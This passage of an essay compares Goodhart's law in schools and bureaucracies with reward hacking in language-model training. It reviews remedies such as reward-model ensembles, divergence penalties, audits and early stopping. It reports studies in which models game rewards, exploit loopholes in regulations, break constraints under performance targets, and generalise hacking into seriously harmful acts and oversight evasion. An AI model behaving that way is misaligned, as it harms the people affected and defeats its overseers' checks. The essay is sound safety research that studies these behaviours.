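The audits would be the main expense. Studying only targets that were already audited would bias the results, because an authority that checks its figures probably deters gaming. The researchers would therefore have to commission their own audits, such as a retest of a few hundred pupils or a survey of patients, and keep the findings from whoever pays the rewards.

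The machine learning part would cost much less. Designers of new benchmarks could write twice as many questions as they need and withhold a random half for two years. Researchers would then compare each system's scores on the two halves. Faulty questions should affect both halves equally, so a gap between the scores would point to contamination or gaming.

Both halves of the study would have to keep measures abandoned along the way in the sample. An authority may drop a target because it has served its purpose or because everyone has learned to cheat, and the official announcement may be the same either way.

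## Do the same remedies work in institutions and in training?

If Goodhart effects in schools and in language models have the same cause, a remedy that removes the cause should help in both. But the same remedy can also help with problems that have different causes, as rest does with flu and a sprained ankle. A remedy that works in both places is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause unless it works for the same reason in each.

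### Several measures at once

Manheim advises a team that picks basketball players by height to use a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience instead. The usual counterpart in machine learning is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

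Suppose all five models score a sound answer 6, but score a flawed answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 12. The flawed answer has the higher average, 6.4, but the sound answer wins if only the lowest score counts. If all five models overrate padding and score a padded answer 8, the padded answer wins however the scores are combined.

Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree on about that share. They kept the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 30% higher when the labels were clean. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, though only a twentieth as strong as a single reward model needed. *Scalable Ensembling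 For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate outputs, which needs fewer computing resources, also helps.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, not just in fine-tuning.

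The arithmetic is the same for people. If $k$ evaluators each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

In the earlier hiring example, luck accounted for half of the winner's lead. Averaging five tests with independent luck would cut that share to a sixth. If luck had a correlation of 0.5 between tests, it would still account for three eighths, and adding more tests could not bring it below a third.

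An ensemble therefore resembles several examiners marking the same student's exam. It reduces regressional effects, and also extremal ones if the models disagree about unfamiliar answers. It would not stop drilling, which raises the mark from every examiner, but setting different exams might. In Chicago, teachers who would have had to falsify two different tests were much less likely to cheat, but this was probably because of the extra work, which is no obstacle to a language model.

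### Weaker pressure

A smaller bonus gives teachers less reason to game the exam, but also less reason to teach. In the Indian trial, the weaker, shared bonus produced about half as much learning as the individual one. In theory, a weak bonus is better only when the work it rewards displaces enough valuable work that it doesn't reward.

The counterpart in training is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, can fail when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. *Correlated Proxies* instead recommends the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts one, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. In the earlier example of a model that exploits rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, the KL divergence was 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so even a light penalty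 would rule the exploit out.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also prove a guarantee. If proxy and goal have a correlation of $r$ under the starting behaviour, and gains are measured in standard deviations, then

$$\text{gain on goal} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain on proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a gain of 0.9 on the proxy guarantees a gain of at least 0.375 on the goal.

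The guarantee requires comparing the situations a program reaches as well as its actions. For example, in a simulation of insulin treatment, a program can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its actions but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows how well programs achieved the goal under different penalties (higher numbers are better).

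| Task | Starting behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. The figures overstate how well each penalty works, because each comes from the penalty strength that worked best. A designer who can't observe the goal would need an audit measure to find that strength.

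A smaller bonus for teachers and a stronger penalty on changes in a model's behaviour both limit extremal effects, because they keep behaviour closer to the range where the proxy was reliable. But a bonus works by changing what a teacher wants to do. A school rule that limits how far teaching practice can change, such as a minimum number of music lessons, would be closer to the penalty.

### Audits and changing tests

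Developers can't use a penalty to find out which high-scoring answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automated check, or *verifier*, accepts or rejects each answer. It proves that developers can't tell from the complete training record which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would be identical if those answers were right. A method that relies on that record alone, such as a penalty on divergence, therefore can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones.

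The same applies to exam records. Jacob and Levitt could find cheating in them only by making assumptions about how honest classes answer, and they needed a retest to check those assumptions.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Earlier training had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to make errors less probable, 95.2% of all answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%. The task was artificial and the audits never made mistakes, so real audits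 would probably achieve less.

The threat of an unannounced audit can improve a school's behaviour before any auditor arrives, because teachers fear being caught. The audits in this experiment worked by supplying correct labels for training, not by deterrence.

Changing the test is another remedy that the two fields appear to share. Developers increasingly score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They tested the models on a different set of questions and used a stronger judge to provide the gold score. Without dropout, their largest model's gold score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. With about half the criteria removed, it fell 16.4 points. The peaks were about the same, so dropout slowed the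 decline but did not prevent it. Gains on medical questions were smaller.

Changing an exam's content works for a different reason than dropout does, because a new exam can include topics that teachers had neglected, while dropout never adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. If a criterion counts half the time but carries twice the weight when it does, a shortcut that satisfies it earns the same reward on average as it would without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise makes it harder for a model to rely on any one criterion, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

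A field experiment among Chinese local civil servants is a closer match to ensembles. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) found that officials shifted effort towards tasks their evaluator cared about and could see. Officials can also try to influence evaluators with personal favours and flattery, as *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) explains. When officials were uncertain who would evaluate them, they tried less to influence evaluators and their work improved.

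Suppose one of two supervisors, chosen with equal probability, writes an official's evaluation. Flattering only one of them helps half the time, while good work helps whichever is chosen. The official's score is, on average, the mean of the two supervisors' scores, just as a language model can be trained on the mean of several reward models' scores. Flattery that both supervisors enjoy still raises the official's score, as padding that every reward model overrates still raises the language model's.

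Manheim warns that secrecy can make people regard a measure as unfair and stop trusting it. Developers can usually hide or change a rubric without that risk.

### Stopping in time

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why performance on the goal can rise and then fall during training. Each way a program can behave is represented as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves roughly in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then slides along that face.

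In a thought experiment, a walker is scored on how far east she goes, as a proxy for the real goal of going northeast. Each metre east takes her 0.71 metres towards the goal. She then reaches a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east. Each metre along it gains her half a metre on the proxy but loses her 0.26 metres on the goal. If the wall had run 60 degrees north of east, each metre would have gained her the same half-metre on the proxy and 0.97 metres on the goal.

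A walker who knows only that the goal lies within 45 degrees of east can't tell these walls apart. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate, where $\theta$ is the largest possible angle between proxy and goal. Here $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so she would stop at either wall, because the rate falls below 0.71 of its maximum at both.

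In 19.3% of experiments in small simulated worlds, performance on the goal rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but using it sacrificed an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is also no longer guaranteed to work if the designer underestimates the angle.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a signal that needs no second judge during training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. In four training runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest scores, so a developer could stop training when the gap is smallest.

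Stopping training and ending a bonus can both limit extremal effects. But a model keeps its learned behaviour when training stops, whereas teachers may drop the habits a bonus encouraged when it ends. An authority that wants to preserve a moderate change may therefore have to keep paying a moderate bonus. Replacing an exam is more like training a model further on a new reward.

### Supervisors and rubrics

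*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports a randomised trial in 230 Pakistani schools. The trial's registration, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (Andrabi and Brown, 2019), describes a control group in which every teacher received the same raise of about 7%. In another group, the raise depended on pupils' test scores. In a third, it depended on a supervisor's rating, from 0 to 100, of the teacher's effort to improve pupils' academic performance.

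Both schemes raised test scores by about the same amount, but pupils whose teachers were paid for scores did worse on other outcomes than pupils whose teachers were paid on ratings. J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports that score-based pay reduced pupils' love of learning. Teachers attended more under the ratings scheme and taught less well under the score-based one. Andrabi and Brown attribute most of the effects to noise and distortion in the two contracts. Baker uses the same properties in his model to describe a measure.

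A language model applying a rubric is more like an exam than a supervisor, because its list of criteria is fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak or a strong judge, then had the panel check each criterion the judge newly credited. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65% later. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all errors, a criterion required two things and the judge credited an answer that did only one.

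A stronger judge could not fix the rubric itself. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Both the Pakistani teachers and the trained models did worse on qualities their measures left out.

That is evidence that the failures are similar, but not that the same remedy works. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts of judges without a rubric, and such judges have their own weaknesses. Raychev's story-writing models learned to exploit judges that compared whole stories. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study how easily models discover and exploit them. An official who flatters a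 supervisor also exploits a bias, though he can do it deliberately.

Looking for loopholes before using a measure should help with either kind of evaluator. Manheim calls this *pre-gaming*, which means imagining how people could cheat and then changing the incentives to prevent it. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by repairing defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

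### Remedies on one side only

Professional ethics can restrain a teacher from gaming a measure. A model's earlier training can have a similar effect, but a fragile one. People can also choose where they work, while a model can't leave a training run. J-PAL reports that in Pakistan, teachers who added more to their pupils' learning moved to schools that offered performance pay, so the scheme improved those schools partly by changing who taught there.

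Developers, however, can discard a model that has learned to cheat and retrain an earlier copy, while a school can't restore a teacher's earlier habits. Developers can also inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Mahmoud's stopping signal is a simpler, related method that uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers. If developers rewarded models for doing well on such a signal, it would become another proxy.

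### Which pairs support a shared mechanism?

| In institutions | In training | Main Goodhart effect | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several examiners or an uncertain evaluator | Ensemble of reward models | Regressional; adversarial when people court an evaluator | Good: both dilute errors that evaluators don't share |
| Smaller bonus | Penalty on divergence | Extremal | Partial: similar mathematics, different process |
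| Unannounced audit | Audited answers | Adversarial in institutions, causal in training | Partial: both add information, but only people fear the audit |
| New exam content | Rubric dropout | Causal or adversarial | Mostly a shared name |
| Ending a measure | Early stopping | Extremal | Mostly a shared name |
| Supervisor's rating | Judge with a rubric | Causal or adversarial | Poor: the rubric is closer to an exam |

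The remedy that matches best across institutions and training depends on how evaluators' errors combine, not on how a teacher or model comes to exploit them. The match therefore supports the view that Goodhart's law has the same statistical form in both settings. A shared causal process would more likely show up in remedies that change how people or models respond to a measure, such as smaller bonuses or less predictable exams, but the training counterparts of those remedies work differently.

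## When does evidence about institutions support a prediction about AI?

Anyone who cites exam cheating to predict reward hacking is arguing by analogy. They infer that because training runs share some features with schools, they also share a further one. Counting the shared features is a poor test of such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" relates swans in the same logical way as "is congruent with" relates line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

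### Standards for the inference

The philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions. The shared features must be causally related to the predicted feature in the familiar system, and the new system must not be known to lack any of the familiar system's essential properties or causal relations.

Her causal condition rules out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, and he asked for a test. He knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and this attraction. Paul Bartha therefore accepts other kinds of link. He requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the predicted one (*prior association*), and some reason to think that the connection could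 hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases (*potential for generalization*). John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the systems. Even a good analogy may establish only that a prediction deserves a test.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, suggests where to look for critical differences. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells his main example. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes cancer in rats but not in mice, and a trial on people would be unethical, so researchers compared the steps between poison and tumour at which the species might differ. The first stage of metabolism is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively while rats and humans do not, so rats are the better guide. More of the poison also bound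 to DNA in humans than in rats, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as large as in rats.

Steel calls this method *comparative process tracing*. It compares only some of the steps to avoid the *extrapolator's circle*, in which a researcher has to know so much about humans that studying rats becomes unnecessary. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes the method as similar in spirit to the older work on analogy, but more detailed.

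Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that the method is better at explaining effects that have already occurred than at predicting new ones. For example, people had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer. But if nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region, its records can't show whether residents would hang them over beds or fish with them. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so a correct prediction doesn't reveal the mechanism. An engineer could therefore correctly predict that training will corrupt a measure, but misidentify the mechanism and choose the wrong remedy.

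### The argument in three lines

The popular argument from institutions to AI has two premises:

1. Targets corrupted measures in institutions.
2. Reward training optimizes a measure.
3. So reward training will corrupt its measure.

The first premise is true of only some targets. Teachers in the Indian trial could earn a bonus but did little to game it, and ImageNet scores still ranked programs correctly after years of competition. Optimizing a measure is therefore not enough to corrupt it. The argument fails Bartha's test of prior association because the feature it is based on did not cause the corruption.

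In Chicago, cheating was more common where teachers had more to gain from it and where it was easier. That suggests a better version:

1. In institutions, measures became misleading where people could raise them more easily without serving the goal, found out how, and met no effective obstacle.
2. This training run offers an equally easy exploit, training can find it, and nothing will stop it.
3. So the reward will probably overstate how well the system does.

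This version is sound enough, but it faces the extrapolator's circle, because a developer who has established all of the second premise hardly needs the first. Records from schools help only if the developer knows only part of the second premise, for example that an easy exploit exists but not whether training will find it.

Developers can usually test a prediction about AI by running the training and auditing the highest-scoring answers. Evidence about institutions would be most valuable for systems that are too capable or too widely used to test safely, but developers know least about those systems. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, as when researchers try the insecticide used in bed nets on local mosquitoes. Developers can run a similar partial test by planting harmless loopholes in a system's tasks.

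### Where schools and training differ

A known difference doesn't always block an inference. As with the rats, it can turn an estimate into a minimum or a maximum.

Training searches faster and more widely than institutions do. Suppose a shortcut turns up by chance in one attempt in 10,000. A teacher who tries 20 new lesson plans a year has a 0.2% chance of finding it in that time, while a training run that samples a million answers will produce it about 100 times. Evidence from institutions therefore underestimates how often AI will find shortcuts that turn up by chance. It may overestimate how often AI will find shortcuts that require several unrewarded steps, unless the model can plan.

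Evidence from institutions may understate or overstate how much an AI system without people's prior loyalties will game its measures. It may understate gaming because the system lacks people's scruples, like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-carrying robot. It may overstate gaming because people often game measures to protect a career or pay a mortgage, and the system has neither. Real models also vary widely in whatever scruples they have from earlier training, so no single correction for missing loyalties would fit them all. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested models on tasks where a high reward required causing serious harm and getting past a check. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did this on more than half of the tasks, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did it on fewer than a tenth.

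Designers can alter an AI model, so predictions based on institutions overestimate the problem, at least for faults that the designers notice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that began to misbehave broadly after training on insecure code. Further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misbehaviour, even when those answers came from a different subject. According to the paper, this result covers only this type of misbehaviour.

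The same power makes old evidence outdated. Steel calls a policy *structure-altering* if it changes the mechanism that earlier data described, and he understands the Lucas critique as being about such policies. Each round of training may alter a model in this way, so we also need an argument for using measurements of last year's systems to make predictions about next year's.

The institutional record also overestimates how much gaming to expect from AI when developers can audit many more answers, but only for faults that auditors can recognise. If an exploit occurs in one of every 1,000 answers, a developer who checks 10,000 will see it about ten times. But if the checkers can't tell a false technical claim from a true one, checking ten times as many answers won't help them find the false ones.

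When copies of a model share a flaw, the flaw affects the worst case more than the average. If each of 1,000 schools has an independent 4% chance of cheating, about 40 will cheat, and the number will almost never exceed 60. If 1,000 offices use copies of one model that has a 4% chance of carrying an exploit, the expected number of affected offices is still 40, but either none or all of them will be affected. Evidence from institutions therefore underestimates how bad a bad year could be with AI, though it may overestimate how long the trouble would last, since one correction can repair every copy.

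These differences don't cancel out, and their net effect depends on the exploit. Flattery is easy to stumble on and hard for a flattered rater to recognise, so evidence from institutions is more likely to understate how much of it to expect from AI. The same evidence is more likely to overstate the problem of code that crashes, because that is easy to recognise.

### Models given real regulations

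*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, because its researchers trained models under rules that people had already gamed. They built 72 simulated environments, each with a regulation, a role and a scoring scheme. The 32 historical environments use real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those same scenarios in invented worlds.

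A language model with 30 billion parameters read the regulation and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan. A second model predicted the plan's consequences and scored it, and reinforcement learning favoured higher-scoring plans. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the program added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule received no reward.

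In one historical environment, a traveller scores points for reaching her destination cheaply. The trained model produced a plan that used "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight that connects in the city she wants to reach and gets off there. Under the plan, she would take only carry-on luggage, because checked bags go to the last stop, and keep her frequent-flyer account off the booking. Nine of the ten real amendments addressed loopholes that this plan used.

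The table shows what share of the known amendments each method's plans matched. All four methods had the same budget of plans.

| Method | Historical | Planted | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the untrained model | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prompting it repeatedly with the new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolving plans by combining and altering them | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
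| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Four other models, trained the same way, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs.

So language models can find many of the loopholes that people found. The evidence that they learned to do so from reward is much weaker. Training added 7.5 percentage points to what the untrained model achieved on real regulations, and in the invented worlds the untrained model did better. The researchers took the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may have read about them before. The set-up also encouraged variety, because each exploit stopped earning reward once the program had banned it. Ordinary training would let a model repeat the first exploit that worked.

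Two findings bear on the differences between people and models. The models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when the same task was framed as maximizing a score. And multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the loopholes. Limiting divergence from the starting model also made little difference in tests on three environments. However, a loophole counted as found if a single plan used it, so a defence that made exploits much rarer would still have appeared ineffective.

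Much of the pressure may have come from the scoring scheme in the instructions, since the untrained model was given it too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) studies this kind of pressure in 40 simulated work scenarios with performance targets. In one version of each scenario, the agent is directly ordered to achieve the result, while in the other it has only the pressure of the target, so any breach of the rules is not a response to an order. Models often broke ethical, legal or safety constraints and later judged their own conduct unethical.

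A target in a model's instructions resembles a teacher's bonus more closely than reward training does. It does not change the model's weights, and the developer can remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. But an agent that does worse under pressure is not necessarily gaming a target. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), travel-planning agents met fewer of the user's requirements when tasks became longer and tools less reliable, but they may just have made more mistakes.

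### Does gaming spread?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. If people behave the same way, a school that tolerates exam cheating could also see more financial misconduct.

In one task from *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earns a point for each hot spot it films. It carries a welding torch, so it can light fires, film them and delete the torch from its log. The researchers generated 8,993 tasks with varying degrees of harm and trained GPT-4.1 to hack those in which the harm was minor. Its success rate at hacking tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training on tasks without oversight also made it more likely to evade oversight elsewhere.

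The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and the model was told exactly how its reward would be calculated. It may have learned only to look for the flaw in a familiar type of puzzle, rather than to be dishonest more generally. How readily hacking spreads from one problem to another also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems, it spread much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models.

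Few studies of people are comparable to this. Martinelli and colleagues found that cheating grew over time, but on the same kind of exam. In Chicago, cheating affected 1.1% of classrooms per test. If teachers had decided independently about each test, it would have affected 4.3% of classrooms over four tests. The strictest estimate was 3.4%, so the same teachers tended to cheat more than once. Some teachers were evidently more willing to cheat than others, but this doesn't show that cheating on one test made them more willing. A comparable experiment would randomly give some workers a bonus that is easy to game, then measure their honesty in an unrelated task with no bonus.

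Even if gaming spreads from one task to others in people, the cause might not be the same as in AI. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the broad misbehaviour of models trained on insecure code to the erosion of their earlier alignment training. The damage can spread because all of a model's tasks share the same weights. A person who cheats on one task may cheat on others because she has come to see herself differently, or because she noticed that nobody objected. For now, predictions about whether gaming will spread in AI have to rest on experiments with AI.

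### What carries over

Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. They may have the same causes in different amounts, the same causes with different strengths, or different causes altogether. These distinctions help explain why predictions about the direction of an effect transfer more easily than predictions about its size. Predicting the direction requires roughly the same causes, while predicting the size also requires those causes to have the same strengths. No study has measured those strengths in schools and model training on a common scale.

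Timing depends on how fast people or programs find exploits. In the drug-patent environment, the trained model found loopholes in the same order that American lawmakers and courts had closed them, in 2003 and 2013. It then found others that bills now before Congress would close. This result comes from one environment, and the researchers call the pattern a tendency, not a guarantee.

The ratings in the table are judgements of how strongly evidence about institutions can support a prediction about AI. The regressional row is the exception, because its rating is based on mathematics that applies to both institutions and AI.

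| Kind of effect | Direction | Size | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High: top scores overstate the goal | High, once someone measures the noise in the new system | High: starts with the first selection | High: average evaluators whose errors differ |
| Extremal | Low: gains may shrink or reverse outside the tested range | None | None | Moderate: check unusual cases |
| Causal | Moderate: raising the proxy directly need not help the goal | None | None | Moderate: find out by experiment what causes the goal |
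| Adversarial, with the target in the agent's instructions | Moderate: some agents will break rules to reach it | None | Low | Moderate: close easy loopholes or remove the target |
| Adversarial, learned in training | Moderate if an exploit is easy to find and hard to recognise, otherwise low | None | Very low | Low: audits can correct a model, but the threat of one may not deter it |
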